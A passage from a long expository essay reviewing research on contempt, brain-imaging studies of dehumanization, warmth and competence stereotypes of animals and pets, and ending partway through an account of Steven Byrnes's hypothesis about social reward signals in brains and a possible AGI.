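People who despise a group often treat its lack of ability as a sufficient reason. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) separates appraisal respect from recognition respect, which helps to test this reasoning. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character, and people have to earn it. Recognition respect is owed by everyone to every person, because each has what Kant called dignity, whereas a mere object has a price and can be replaced. A judge may have no appraisal respect for a swindler and still owe him a fair hearing. *Contempt as the absence of appraisal, not recognition, respect* (Mason, 2017) applies this distinction to Gervais and Fessler's theory.

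If contempt means withholding recognition respect, lower ability can't justify it, because people don't have to earn this kind of respect through ability. For example, a man who can't read has the same claim to a fair hearing as a judge does.

If contempt means withholding appraisal respect, the argument still has a gap. Appraisal respect depends on character, and being bad at something is not in itself a fault of character. A woman with Alzheimer's disease may be kind and brave and still forget what day it is. Someone could truthfully rate her memory as poor and have no reason to think less of her as a person.

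Inability sometimes reflects on character. A surgeon who can't do a routine operation because he never bothered to learn it deserves a lower opinion, since his incompetence comes from laziness and disregard for his patients. But when people aren't to blame for being less able, their inability is no reason for contempt in either sense. This may be why people who despise a low-status group so often insist that its members are to blame for their position.

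Kant connected dignity with the capacity to reason and to act on moral principles. A more difficult objection is that, if this capacity is what matters, a person with very severe dementia no longer has dignity. Followers of Kant disagree about how to answer, and some would base dignity on belonging to a kind of being that normally has the capacity. But the objection applies only to people who lack the capacity altogether, so it doesn't support contempt for people who are merely less able than others, such as those who reason slowly.

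Gervais and Fessler think that societies committed to equal dignity have made contempt illegitimate except toward people whom everyone considers depraved, such as Nazis. They point out that the word "contempt" has become more than five times rarer in English-language books over two centuries, although a word can fall out of fashion while the feeling survives. Mason replies that they confuse recognition respect with appraisal respect. Even the depraved have dignity, so nobody may deny them recognition respect. People who are bad in more ordinary ways can lose appraisal respect, so contempt for them may be legitimate too.

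She also distinguishes two forms of contempt. People who feel reactive contempt still hold its target to account, and by expressing it they can let him know that he needs to reform. Protesters at the 2017 Women's March on Washington did this when they condemned Donald Trump for sexism and racism. People who feel nonreactive contempt have given up on the person and see him as a case for therapy, someone it would be pointless to reason with. The welfare recipient's neighbour shows reactive contempt if he tells her that she ought to be ashamed of turning down work, which lets her answer that the job would have left nobody to look after her children. If he thinks that people like her are incapable of shame, he won't raise it with her, and she will have no chance to explain.

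## Brain-imaging evidence on whether despised groups are seen as people

The neighbour who thinks a welfare recipient is incapable of shame no longer treats her as someone he could reason with. Some psychologists think people can go further and stop thinking about the minds of a despised group at all. This would be a form of dehumanization, or perceiving or treating people as less than fully human. Few people would tell a researcher that they see drug addicts as objects, and those who did might only be expressing dislike. Brain imaging seemed to offer a way round this problem because it doesn't require participants to report their views.

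### What an fMRI contrast shows

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, not thoughts. When cells in one part of the brain become more active, more oxygenated blood flows to them, and the scanner detects the change. Researchers divide the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and measure the signal in each one while participants do something such as look at a face. Because the whole brain is always active, they subtract the signal measured in another condition, such as looking at a plain cross. If the difference, called a contrast, is larger than chance would easily explain, they colour that voxel on a picture of the brain. An uncoloured voxel may also have responded, but too weakly or inconsistently to pass the test.

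The main claim about despised groups concerns the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), which lies behind the middle of the forehead. In *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (2006), Harris and Fiske review earlier studies in which this region was more active when people formed an impression of a person than of an object. It also responded when people thought about themselves, worked out what someone else believed, or tried to guess another player's decisions in a game. Harris and Fiske concluded that the mPFC activates whenever people think about a person, though they did not claim that this is all it does. By that reasoning, if a photograph of a man fails to activate the region, the viewer may not be thinking of him as a person.

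### The 2006 study

Harris and Fiske predicted that the medial prefrontal cortex would respond to every kind of group except those stereotyped as both cold and incompetent. They had 254 students rate 80 photographs, and kept 48 that each aroused one of the stereotype content model's four emotions (pride, envy, pity and disgust) more than the other three. Ten Princeton undergraduates then looked at these photographs in the scanner for six seconds each, and chose which of the four emotions they mostly felt. The photographs meant to arouse disgust showed homeless people and drug addicts.

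Twelve other students did the same task with eight photographs of objects. These included vomit and an overflowing toilet to evoke disgust, and a sports car and a stack of money to evoke envy. The researchers wanted to know whether the response to homeless people and addicts would resemble the response to disgusting objects.

Photographs of groups that aroused pride, envy and pity all activated the mPFC more than the cross did. For photographs of homeless people and addicts, and for the disgusting objects, mPFC activation did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. The photographs of homeless people and addicts did activate the left insula and right amygdala, which Harris and Fiske consider consistent with disgust. They concluded that people may perceive such groups as less than human. They wrote that the result might help to explain hate crimes and genocide if other researchers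 confirmed and extended it.

Unexpectedly, the pictures of money and the sports car activated a small patch of the mPFC, five voxels in size. Participants explained that they had envied the wealthy owner, not the object. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the region can respond to a picture with nobody in it, depending on what the viewer imagines.

### A response just below the threshold

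A response that isn't statistically significant can still be well above zero. Harris and Fiske also measured how strongly each kind of photograph affected the parts of the mPFC that the pride, envy and pity photographs had activated. The table gives the largest t value for each kind of photograph. A t value is the size of a response relative to how much it varied between participants.

| Emotion | Groups shown | Predicted emotion chosen | t in voxels active for all three other emotions | t in voxels active for any of them |
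|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | Middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes | 70% | 3.96 | 4.03 |
| Envy | Rich people, business professionals | 52% | 4.27 | 4.89 |
| Pity | Elderly people, disabled people | 83% | 3.55 | 4.39 |
| Disgust | Homeless people, drug addicts | 64% | 2.79 | 3.06 |

(For the first three rows, "all three other emotions" means pride, envy and pity together.)

Harris and Fiske set their threshold for the brain data at .01. With ten participants, a two-sided test at that level requires a t value of about 3.25, and the response to photographs of homeless people and addicts fell just short. At the more common threshold of .05, which the researchers used when they selected the photographs, 2.26 would have been enough. So the mPFC did respond to homeless people and addicts, but less strongly or less consistently than to the other groups. The response to the pride photographs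 would also have missed a stricter threshold of .001, but that would not show that Princeton students see Olympic athletes as objects.

The comparison in the table is also biased against the disgust photographs. The researchers chose these voxels because they had responded to pride, envy or pity. The chosen voxels would therefore tend to respond less to disgust, the one category not used to choose them, even if disgust photographs generally produced no weaker a response than the others.

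A better test compares the response to one kind of photograph directly with the average response to the other three. The 2006 paper is confusing about the result. In the main text, Harris and Fiske report no significant mPFC activity for the disgust photographs in this comparison, but in a footnote they call the comparison significant for both disgust and pity. They may mean that both kinds drew a significantly weaker response than the rest. On either reading, the result was the same for elderly and disabled people as for homeless people and addicts, so this comparison can't support the claim that people dehumanize only groups that seem both cold and incompetent. Harris and Fiske base that claim on the comparison with the cross, in which the pity photographs produced significantly more mPFC activity.

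Ten participants is a small sample. Harris and Fiske argue that the design makes up for this because each participant saw every kind of photograph, which let them compare each person's responses with one another. But one or two unusual students could still have changed the result. A small sample also makes it easy to miss a moderate response, which is a serious problem when the main finding is that a response was missing.

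Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues (2021) warn in *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* that single imaging studies are prone to false positives because of small samples and insufficient statistical correction. The 2006 paper mentions no correction for testing thousands of voxels at once. Its photographs of homeless people and addicts also differed from the others in visual complexity, so part of the difference in brain activity may come from the images rather than from how people judge these groups.

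### From a quiet region to a denied mind

Even if the mPFC does respond less to homeless people, researchers would still have to show that a weaker response means less thought about those people's minds. Inferring a mental process from brain activity, known as reverse inference, is risky because one region usually takes part in several processes.

The region may instead respond to people who seem similar to the viewer. *Denying Humanity* (2018), by Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues, tested this by scanning 24 adults from the Boston area who rated ten targets, including Americans, surgeons, Muslims, homeless people, puppies and rats. Participants rated how "evolved" each target seemed on a scale from an ape-like figure to an upright human. They separately rated how much they liked the target, how much it resembled them, and how much its members differed from one another.

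Activity in the mPFC did not track ratings of humanity or liking. In a part of the mPFC near the area Harris and Fiske had reported, it did track similarity to oneself, though only at a lenient threshold. A Princeton student may therefore have shown less activity for a homeless man because he seemed unlike her. But elderly and disabled people presumably also seemed unlike most of these students, whose average age was under 20, and photographs of those groups did activate the region.

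The differences in mPFC activity could also arise because the region responds when people think about themselves. Harris and Fiske asked participants what they felt, and a photograph of a rich man might make a student think about her own prospects more than a photograph of an addict does. The study of objects partly answers this objection, because participants also reported their feelings about the objects and mPFC activity mostly stayed below the threshold. But a picture of a cemetery may prompt less thought about oneself than a picture of a disabled person, even if both arouse pity.

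If low activity in the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC) were a general sign of dehumanization, it should also occur when people are likened to animals. *Seeing human* (Jack, Dawson and Norr, 2013) examined two brain networks, one more active when people reason about minds and the other when they reason about mechanical processes. In the first study, participants saw images and heard short stories that likened humans to animals or machines, or contrasted humans with them. The results conflicted with earlier research, so the researchers ran a second study closer in design to that work, using pictures of humans, animals and machines without social context.

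Likening humans to animals mainly changed activity in regions associated with mechanical reasoning and had less effect on the network for reasoning about minds. Across the two studies, only one region was consistently more active when participants saw something as human, and it was in the parietal lobe, not the mPFC. People can evidently respond to a comparison with animals without the mPFC change that Harris and Fiske treated as a sign of dehumanization.

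Bruneau and colleagues found their best candidate for a sign of dehumanization in the left inferior frontal cortex. Activity there tracked ratings of how human each group was, even after the researchers controlled for the other three ratings. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex tracked liking instead. The researchers take this as evidence that dehumanizing a group is a different process from disliking it.

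The same distinction appears in the ratings. Participants liked puppies more than homeless people (15.48 against 10.01 on a scale from 0 to 20) but rated puppies as far less human (6.44 against 15.80). Homeless people's humanness rating was also much closer to that of surgeons (18.36) than to that of any animal. Participants may have answered more politely than they felt, but their ratings fit the idea that people see homeless people as somewhat less human, though still human.

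The evidence for the inferior frontal region is also limited. The region responded most to animals, less to low-status groups and least to high-status groups, but the difference between the two human groups was only marginally significant (p = .074). Other researchers had found activity in nearby areas when people compared the social rank of famous people, so Bruneau and colleagues suggest that the region may respond to rank. If so, its activity would not by itself show that people deny low-status groups a mind, since someone can think of a cleaner as low in rank without doubting that she has a mind.

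The insula and amygdala are also uncertain signs of disgust. In the 2006 study, photographs of every kind of group activated both areas more than the cross did. The amygdala responded more strongly to photographs of homeless people and addicts than to the others. The insula also responded more strongly to these photographs, but it did the same for photographs of rich people and professionals, whom few people find disgusting. Some photographs in this line of research showed addicts with drug paraphernalia, so students might have been reacting to a needle rather than the person holding it.

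Merritt and colleagues combined 50 imaging studies that compared responses to people's own group and to an out-group, and their results give a further reason for caution about the insula. The front part of the insula was more active for people's own group in some comparisons and for the out-group in others, though the out-group effect was more consistent. The researchers suggest that out-group members may draw more attention because they are less familiar. Attention could therefore explain some of the activity that other researchers have interpreted as disgust.

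The same analysis gives some support to the idea that people think more about the minds of their own group. The upper part of the mPFC was more consistently active for a person's own group than for out-groups. However, this area is about three centimetres above the one Harris and Fiske reported. Across 80 comparisons involving race, no region was consistently more active for people's own race, although studies of empathy did show a difference in the upper mPFC. The analysis did not sort groups by warmth and competence, so it can't show whether despised groups differ from pitied ones.

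### Asking what someone likes to eat

In a follow-up published in 2007, Harris and Fiske showed participants pictures of people and asked them to judge either each person's age or food preferences. The mPFC responded more to groups that arouse disgust when participants judged food preferences than when they judged age.

This suggests that a weak response to homeless people does not come from a fixed inability to think about their minds. A soup kitchen volunteer might serve a hundred men without wondering about any of them, but start wondering when he has to ask each man whether he wants soup or a sandwich. Harris and Fiske had mentioned a similar result in 2006. When white participants looked at Black faces as members of a category, the amygdala and insula responded, but these effects disappeared when the task made participants consider each face as an individual.

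The food question does not prove that participants had previously denied anyone a mind, though. A question about preferences should lead people to think about the mind of whoever is in the picture, and would probably raise brain activity for a surgeon too. Inattention explains the result as well as dehumanization does, but the two call for different remedies. A prompt may be enough for people who are merely inattentive, whereas someone who considers addicts worthless may know perfectly well what addicts like to eat and not care.

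People may also avoid thinking about a homeless man's feelings because they expect it to be painful or tiring, or fear it will oblige them to help. Scanning people who have been told what to look at can't distinguish this reluctance from a lack of empathy. A more informative test lets people choose between sharing a person's feelings and describing the person's appearance, then measures what they feel when told to share the feelings. If they usually choose description but feel as much for an addict as for anyone else once they try, they are avoiding empathy. If they feel little even then, reluctance alone doesn't explain their response.

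### Whether other researchers have repeated the result

Researchers disagree about whether anyone outside the original laboratory has replicated the 2006 finding. Bruneau and colleagues report that Krendl replicated it in 2016 with participants who looked at groups such as homeless people and businessmen. But in *Differences in Explicit Stereotype Activation among Social Groups* (2020), Yang, White and colleagues state that nobody else has replicated the brain-imaging findings.

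The two statements may refer to different things. Homeless people and businessmen differ in status, wealth and resemblance to most participants, as well as in perceived competence. A weaker response to homeless people than to businessmen would repeat part of the result, but it would not show that the effect is absent for pitied groups. Showing that requires a study with groups from all four combinations of high or low warmth and competence. Yang and colleagues may have meant that no other laboratory had repeated this fuller pattern.

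In *The good, the bad, and the in-between*, Delplanque and Van Overwalle (2026) scanned participants in Belgium as they read sentences about all four kinds of group, represented by the rich, the poor, military people and welfare recipients. The sentences used an insulting Dutch name for welfare recipients. The poor represented groups seen as warm but incompetent because participants in a pilot study had rated them as fairly warm, unlike the Americans in the 2002 survey. Following Harris and Fiske, the researchers predicted that the mPFC would be involved for every group except welfare recipients. They did not find the predicted effect in the mPFC for any of the four groups.

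Their study was not a direct repeat, however, because it measured repetition suppression, a drop in a region's response when the same information comes up twice. Researchers often take this drop as a sign that the region stores that information, but a region could help people think about the poor without showing it. The researchers also split their 30 participants into two sets of 15, each of which read about only two groups, and calculated that the study could reliably detect only large effects. The result does not support the 2006 finding, but it is only weak evidence against it.

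Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that people process despised groups differently, though not necessarily as objects. Chinese students saw a group's name followed by a word, and had to decide quickly whether the word matched the group's stereotype. They responded faster when the word matched for most groups, but slower for groups seen as cold and incompetent, such as beggars and drug addicts.

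In a second experiment, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 22 students. For every kind of group, a word that didn't match the group's stereotype produced a larger N400, a brain signal that grows when a word is hard to fit with what came before. The students therefore knew the stereotypes of despised groups as well as those of other groups. Words that matched a despised group's stereotype also produced a larger early signal that researchers associate with attention. If anything, the students noticed these groups more, which fits poorly with the idea that people overlook them. But the despised groups included terrorists and criminals, and people have good reason to pay attention to someone who may be dangerous.

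There is also evidence that a weaker mPFC response is not specific to groups seen as cold and incompetent. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which men with hostile sexist attitudes showed a weaker response to sexualised images of women. These men may find the women attractive and feel no disgust. If a weaker response does mean less thought about someone's mind, it can occur with attraction as well as contempt.

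### Does prejudice make people seem less human?

The psychologist Harriet Over has challenged the broader theory behind this research, that people are more willing to harm an out-group when they see its members as less human. Much of the support for this theory comes from the historical record. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* gives the examples of Nazi propaganda that compared Jews with rats and Hutu propaganda that compared Tutsis with snakes. But Nazi propagandists also accused Jews of plotting against Germany, which only humans could do. Someone who hates a group may insult its members by comparing them with animals while still attributing human vices to them.

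Over finds a related problem in laboratory research. Many psychologists measure dehumanization by asking which human traits or emotions a group has. She objects that their lists often leave out undesirable human traits, such as jealousy, dishonesty and disloyalty. If a questionnaire contains mainly attractive traits, anyone who dislikes a group will give that group a low score, and the researcher will mistake dislike for dehumanization. When other researchers included both good and bad traits, they found no sign that participants saw out-groups as less human. A similar result appears in the title of another study, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*.

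Jeroen Vaes, Maria Paola Paladino and Nick Haslam replied to Over, and Vaes and colleagues continue to defend dehumanization research in their 2026 review. They concede that she has exposed an important weakness in trait questionnaires, but argue that dehumanization is a matter of degree, so people can deny a group some human qualities and grant it others. A man who calls immigrants cunning may still underestimate their grief when a child dies. *Dehumanization and mass violence* distinguishes two parts of having a mind, which are agency, including complex thought and intention, and experience, including the capacity to suffer. Propaganda about a conspiracy emphasises agency, so it doesn't show that the propagandists also recognised that their victims could suffer.

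Vaes and colleagues also describe a way to separate humanity from likeability. Participants rate how typical each trait is of a group and, separately, how human the trait is. If they rate the most human traits as the least typical of the group, this suggests dehumanization, even when some of those traits are unpleasant. A study that applied this method to part of the critics' design found dehumanization of out-groups beyond what prejudice explained. This finding is good evidence against the claim that the effect disappears once a questionnaire includes human vices, but it doesn't show that dehumanization causes people to harm anyone, which is the more important part of the theory.

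Vaes and colleagues also review evidence that dehumanization and dislike develop separately. In two studies, researchers put children aged three to six into arbitrary groups and tested whether they understood that other people can hold false beliefs. Children liked the other group less whether or not they had this understanding. Only those who had it rated the other group as less human, and the tendency was stronger in those who could also reason about what one person thinks another believes. The researchers controlled for age. Vaes and colleagues infer that people must be able to recognise that others have minds before they can deny it.

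One proposal is that people perceive minds in two steps, first detecting that something has a mind and then deciding how much of one it has. Four studies tested this by recording electrical activity from the scalp while participants viewed a series of human faces with an occasional doll-like face. About 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, the brain responded differently to humans and dolls, whether the faces belonged to the participants' own group or another. A later signal, which peaks between 250 and 500 milliseconds, usually differed less between humans and dolls when the faces belonged to an out-group.

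On this account, people recognise at once that an out-group member is human, and only afterwards give that person's mind less weight. This is much more plausible than the idea that they see the person as an object. But unfamiliarity could produce the same later effect. People find it harder to tell apart faces from another ethnic group, so they may also find it harder to tell such a face from a doll's. Vaes and colleagues reply that the weaker signal correlated with an indirect measure of how much mind participants attributed to the faces. The experiments compared people's own group with out-groups in general, and did not test whether people give less weight to the minds of groups that seem cold and incompetent than to those of groups they pity.

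Other research casts doubt on such a sharp contrast. In studies reviewed in *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization* (2026), participants rated people with physical disabilities, who usually attract pity, as less human on a blatant measure of dehumanization and attributed fewer mental states and human traits to them, but not fewer human emotions. Americans also rated obese people as less human on the blatant measure, but did not deny them emotions. Correlations between the measures range from none to moderate, so a group can seem dehumanized in one study and not in another because the researchers measured different things.

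Some dehumanization questionnaires count rationality, maturity and refinement as distinctively human. People who think a group is incompetent will tend to rate it low on these traits, so they will appear to dehumanize it almost by definition. Vaes and colleagues acknowledge this problem in comparisons of adults with children and in research on people with intellectual disabilities. They point out that simplifying one's speech for someone who may struggle to follow can be a way of recognising that person's full humanity. For example, a nurse who explains an injection slowly to a man with an intellectual disability thinks he understands less than most patients do, but she is also paying close attention to his mind.

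## Judging other species by warmth and competence

The nurse and her patient are both human, and nearly all the research on warmth and competence has likewise had people judge other people. When people judge animals, the judge and the judged differ in kind as well as in status, as they would if a far more capable AGI judged humans. Studying animals also helps to separate causes that occur together when people judge people. A man who pities the elderly has probably been fond of an old person, expects to grow old himself, and knows how bad it would sound to say he despised them. None of this applies when he judges a duck, and nobody blames a duck for its lack of intelligence, so blame should not get in the way of pity. If seeming warm and incompetent is enough to attract pity, friendly but unintelligent animals should attract it.

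The warmth and competence test works for animals only if people credit them with intentions. Sevillano and Fiske (2016), in *Warmth and competence in animals*, argue that people do, and that an animal's abilities matter to people because of what it could do to them. A dog that growls at a postman seems to mean him harm, and its strength determines how much harm it can do. A review, *Animals as social objects* (2016), adds that animals, like rival human groups, can seem to threaten people's material interests or values.

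### Four clusters of species

Sevillano and Fiske had people rate familiar animals for warmth and competence, and the species fell into four clusters. According to Inverse's *Dogs Are the Most Admired Animal, Fish Are the Least*, 135 Americans gave the ratings. A second study connected judgements of warmth and competence with how people feel about animals and treat them, and a third linked animals to human groups with similar reputations. The table is based on Faunalytics' *How Stereotyping Affects Our Attitudes And Behavior Toward Animals*, a summary for animal advocates.

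| Cluster | Warmth | Competence | Examples | Emotion | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companions | High | High | Dogs, monkeys | Fondness | Help and preserve |
| Predators | Low | High | Tigers, bears, whales | Awe | Hunt and kill, but also manage and preserve |
| Prey | Moderate | Low | Cows, rabbits, pigs | Indifference | Protect, but also ignore |
| Pests | Low | Low | Rats, mice, chickens, fish | Contempt | Kill or ignore |

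The contempt for pests matches the stereotype content model, but people reported indifference toward prey animals such as rabbits, where the model predicts pity. They also said they would protect these animals, which is odd if they gave the animals' interests no weight. Perhaps they felt little for them but still thought that nobody should mistreat them. Prey animals may also be a poor test of the prediction, because people saw them as only moderately warm.

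Other researchers have found similar clusters. Swim, Guerriero and colleagues, in *The effects of stereotypes about animals’ competence and warmth on empathy choice*, replicated all four in two samples, mostly of American college students. Patinadan and Dillon (2022), in *Friends, food or worth fighting for*, asked 323 people in Singapore to rate 16 animals. The 42 members of a vegetarian society and 76 members of an animal welfare group among them sorted the animals almost exactly as the other participants did, except for the chicken. Strong moral views about animals evidently need not change the stereotypes much. But the clusters did not fully match the model's four combinations, and the researchers looked for four because the model has four, so their study can't confirm that number. They suggest that people might pity cows and lambs, but they did not measure emotions.

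### The wallon experiment

Sevillano and Fiske (2019), in *Stereotypes, emotions, and behaviors associated with animals*, invented a species, the "wallon", and varied how warm and how competent they made it sound to 165 participants. People already know that cows become beef and that snakes can bite, which could influence how they judge real animals. Nobody had any feelings about wallons beforehand, so existing dislike could not have produced the stereotype.

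Friendly, intelligent wallons aroused fondness and delight, and unfriendly, unintelligent ones aroused contempt and disgust. Unfriendly but intelligent wallons mainly seemed threatening and did not inspire the awe that people had reported for predators. That awe may depend on more than the listed traits, such as a tiger's size and beauty, or the safety of seeing it behind bars. Friendly but unintelligent wallons aroused no specific emotion.

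The results for treatment were closer to the BIAS map. Participants were more willing to support or help warm wallons and less willing to kill or trap them. They were more willing to conserve or monitor competent wallons and less willing to ignore them or let them die off. This is a cleaner division than Froehlich and Schulte found for immigrants in Germany. "Passive" is a loose label for the responses tied to competence, though, because conserving a species takes money and planning, and letting it die off is at least as drastic as trapping some of its members.

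If participants wanted to help the friendly, unintelligent wallons, they must have had some motive other than the pity that the map predicts. They may have thought that people ought to help harmless animals. Alternatively, the effect of warmth on helping may have come mostly from the friendly, intelligent wallons, which participants were fond of.

In the second study, 112 participants matched 25 real species with realistic scenarios. The scenarios for active help were a national health campaign for animals and a budget to be divided among organisations that support different species. Active harm meant biological research, or shooting, trapping and poisoning animals that cause problems. Passive help included parks and restricted areas, and passive harm included ignoring accidental deaths and leaving a species out of vaccination.

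Participants generally matched warm species with active help and competent species with passive help, and they matched pests with both active and passive harm. In two cases they were more generous than the model predicted. They saw predators as suitable for active help despite their coldness, and they saw prey animals as more suitable for parks and protected areas than their low competence implied.

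This study is weaker evidence than the experiment with wallons, because people can say that a scenario fits a species without wanting it to happen. Anyone who knows that laboratories use mice will match mice with biological research, even if they want the laboratories to stop.

### Why nobody pitied the wallons

A short description of an imaginary animal may be too thin to arouse much feeling. But equally imaginary wallons aroused contempt, disgust and delight, so a lack of detail could explain the absence of pity only if pity needs more detail than these other emotions do. People had also reported indifference, not pity, toward cows and rabbits, which they know well. They have a motive to avoid pitying cows, because pity would make eating beef less pleasant, but that motive doesn't apply to wallons, which nobody eats.

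A better explanation is that people feel pity in response to misfortune, and nothing bad had happened to the wallons. An animal that is friendly and not very clever may be content. Elderly and disabled people, the usual examples of pitied groups, are associated with illness, loss or dependence, so people may pity them more for these supposed misfortunes than for seeming warm but not competent. Housewives would be a useful comparison because the model puts them in the same category, but their position involves no obvious misfortune.

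Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a friendly, unintelligent wallon had caught its leg in a trap. To find out whether pity needs a personal tie, they could tell other participants the same story and add that the participant had looked after the wallon since it was young. If people still felt nothing in particular, that would be stronger evidence against the model itself.

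Another reason, suggested by Swim and colleagues' research, is that people find it hard to imagine what a less competent animal feels. Participants saw 48 photographs of animals from 16 species. For each photograph, they chose whether to share the animal's feelings or describe its appearance, and then wrote three words. They chose description more often than empathy for every kind of animal, but chose empathy more often for species seen as competent than for those seen as incompetent. Warmth had a smaller effect, which was only marginally significant in the first of the two studies.

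In the second study, participants also said how much they would give to each species through an animal welfare organisation, from nothing to $30.

| | Seen as competent | Seen as incompetent |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen as warm** | $18.19 (cats, elephants, horses, monkeys) | $11.41 (cows, ducks, hamsters, rabbits) |
| **Seen as cold** | $17.67 (bears, leopards, lions, tigers) | $8.94 (chickens, hippos, lizards, snakes) |

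Giving money is a deliberate form of help, so the BIAS map implies that it should depend mainly on warmth. Here, however, competence mattered much more than warmth, which had a reliable effect only among species judged incompetent. Rarity may explain part of the effect of competence, since people who give to tigers and elephants may be worried about extinction, and few people have that worry about ducks.

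Participants also found it harder to empathise with species they saw as incompetent, which partly accounted for their choices. The researchers suggest that people infer emotions more easily in animals whose minds seem similar to their own. If so, competence means something different when people judge animals. A woman who visits a forgetful old man doesn't doubt that he can be lonely, but she may doubt that a duck can be, because it seems stupid. Low competence could then remove pity for animals by making their suffering harder to imagine, which might also explain why people were indifferent to prey animals.

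The animals in the photographs had neutral expressions, however, so the study can't show how people would react to an animal in distress. Visible pain might make empathy easier, but Swim and colleagues point out that it might also make people avoid empathy, especially if they couldn't do anything about the cause.

Two dimensions may also be too few for animals. A lamb and a toad could seem equally harmless and dim, but most people would find it easier to feel sorry for the lamb. *Animals are diverse*, a later review by Sevillano and Fiske, adds physical appearance, capacity for emotion, bodily needs and whether a species is domestic or wild. Faunalytics' *Understanding How Humans Perceive Different Animals* describes a study in which 509 people rated photographs on 11 dimensions.

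### Pets and the control that comes with affection

Rabbits belong to the cluster that people regard with indifference, yet someone who keeps a rabbit may pay for an operation to save it. *Companions, Captives, Kin* (2024), a review of research on pets, points out that people also eat many of the species they keep as pets, including rabbits, horses and fish. New Zealand officials endorse trapping and poisoning ferrets and rats, which are common pets elsewhere. A personal tie can evidently lead people to care about an animal even if they are indifferent to its species. An owner usually feels fond of her rabbit, but she will probably pity it too if it falls ill.

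She is fond of the rabbit and also controls almost every part of its life. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued in *Dominance and Affection: The Making of Pets* (1984) that domination produces a victim when there is no affection and a pet when there is. In his view, affection makes the domination gentler and easier to accept, but does not end it. Tuan used "pet" for anything that a powerful person keeps for pleasure, display or prestige, including bonsai trees, slaves, court fools and children. Kirkus Reviews quoted his description of a pet as "a diminished being".

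Breeding supports Tuan's thesis most strongly. He discusses Pekinese dogs, which breeders have altered to look like young animals, and fish that they have turned into colourful ornaments. In about 1860, British breeders began to select dogs mainly for appearance, and welfare organisations now criticise breed standards for encouraging defects that make dogs ill and shorten their lives. Affection helps cause this harm, because buyers fall in love with a puppy's bulging eyes and breeders then produce more dogs like it. The owner may then devotedly nurse her dog through a condition caused by the features people found appealing.

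Confinement and neutering are more mixed, since they can serve either the owner or the animal. Owners often keep rabbits and guinea pigs caged for most of the day without others of their own kind, which suits the owner better than the animal. A dog may resent his lead, but it keeps him out of traffic. One owner may have a dog neutered to make him easier to manage, and another to protect the dog's health. Only the second motive resembles paternalism. Tuan's account is mainly about control that serves the owner.

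Some of Tuan's claims go too far. He wrote that affection is possible only in unequal relationships, which would rule out affection between friends. *Companions, Captives, Kin* accepts that pet-keeping involves domination but criticises him for treating very different relationships as the same, from the sexual abuse of a Roman slave to the stunting of a tree's roots. It cites the sociologist David Blouin, who found that some American dog owners value their dogs mainly for their uses, some treat them as substitute people, and others see them as creatures with interests of their own. Tuan also wrote that all successful training depends on displaying "an unchallengeable power". *Fulfilling Your Dog's Potential* notes that he seems to have had dominance-based training in mind, which more recent writers distinguish from "positive" methods centred on the dog.

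His examples show that people can love an animal and still control it in ways that harm it. To learn whether fonder owners generally control their pets more or less than other owners do, researchers would have to measure affection and control across many households.

In *Ambivalent Speciesism*, the philosopher Frauke Albersmeier (2024) compares affection for animals that seem "cute but dumb" with benevolent sexism, and suggests that this affection makes people more comfortable with animals' low status. She also thinks that people sometimes call animals trustworthy because they consider them too stupid to deceive anyone. The animal then seems warm because of its supposed incompetence, although the stereotype content model treats warmth and competence as separate judgements. Such approval can be fragile. An owner who believes that his dog is loyal may punish it for snapping in self-defence,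 much as Jackman's account would predict for a subordinate who stops deferring.

Albersmeier offers little experimental evidence and says that researchers have barely begun to study the subject. But she challenges the BIAS map's claim that people neglect those they consider incompetent, suggesting that people may also neglect animals because they consider them capable. Someone who believes that animals can sense a coming flood, for example, might see no need to rescue them.

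## How human social drives might work in an AGI

Someone who keeps a dog usually wants it to be happy and to like her. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, thinks that motives like these come from a few reward signals in the brain, and that programmers could give an AGI something similar. Both ideas are hypothetical, since nobody has identified the brain circuit he describes or built the kind of AGI he has in mind, which would learn and plan roughly as a human brain does.

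The stereotype content model assumes that whoever judges a group has human emotions. An AGI would have similar reactions only if something in its design produced them.

### Rewards, drives and desires

Byrnes believes that the brain learns by reinforcement. A rule called the reward function produces a positive signal in some situations and a negative one in others, and the learner comes to favour thoughts and actions that came just before positive signals. Programmers write this rule for an AI, while Byrnes thinks that in humans it is innate and operates in the hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain.

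In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) distinguishes rewards from the things people want. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal in its brain, not the cheese. Innate drives are the circuits that produce such signals, while desires are learned. If lying down has often brought relief, a tired man comes to want a nap for its own sake, but he will keep wanting naps only as long as they keep bringing rewards.

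A thought alone can trigger reward or punishment. A woman frightened by a large spider stays uneasy after she closes her eyes, because her brain punishes the belief that a spider is nearby as well as the sight of it. In the same way, a mother can be distressed by the thought that her son is ill in another country.

### The four signals

Byrnes sorts the main social rewards by whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about you. "Friend" here includes anyone you like or admire.

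| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their good opinion feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good and their pleasure feels bad | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

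A pianist gets Sympathy Reward when she hears that her old teacher has recovered from an illness, and Approval Reward when he praises her playing. She gets Schadenfreude Reward when a rival she hates plays a wrong note, and any pleasure she then takes in needling him about it is Provocation Reward.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests how a brain could produce these signals. The difficulty is that people learn their concepts during their lives, so the genes can't specify in advance what the thought "my teacher is ill" will look like in a particular brain. He proposes four steps:

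1. Innate detectors for such things as faces and voices set off a signal that one is thinking of another person. With experience, thinking about someone absent sets it off too.
2. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Any feeling it represents at that moment is therefore likely to be what the other person seems to feel.
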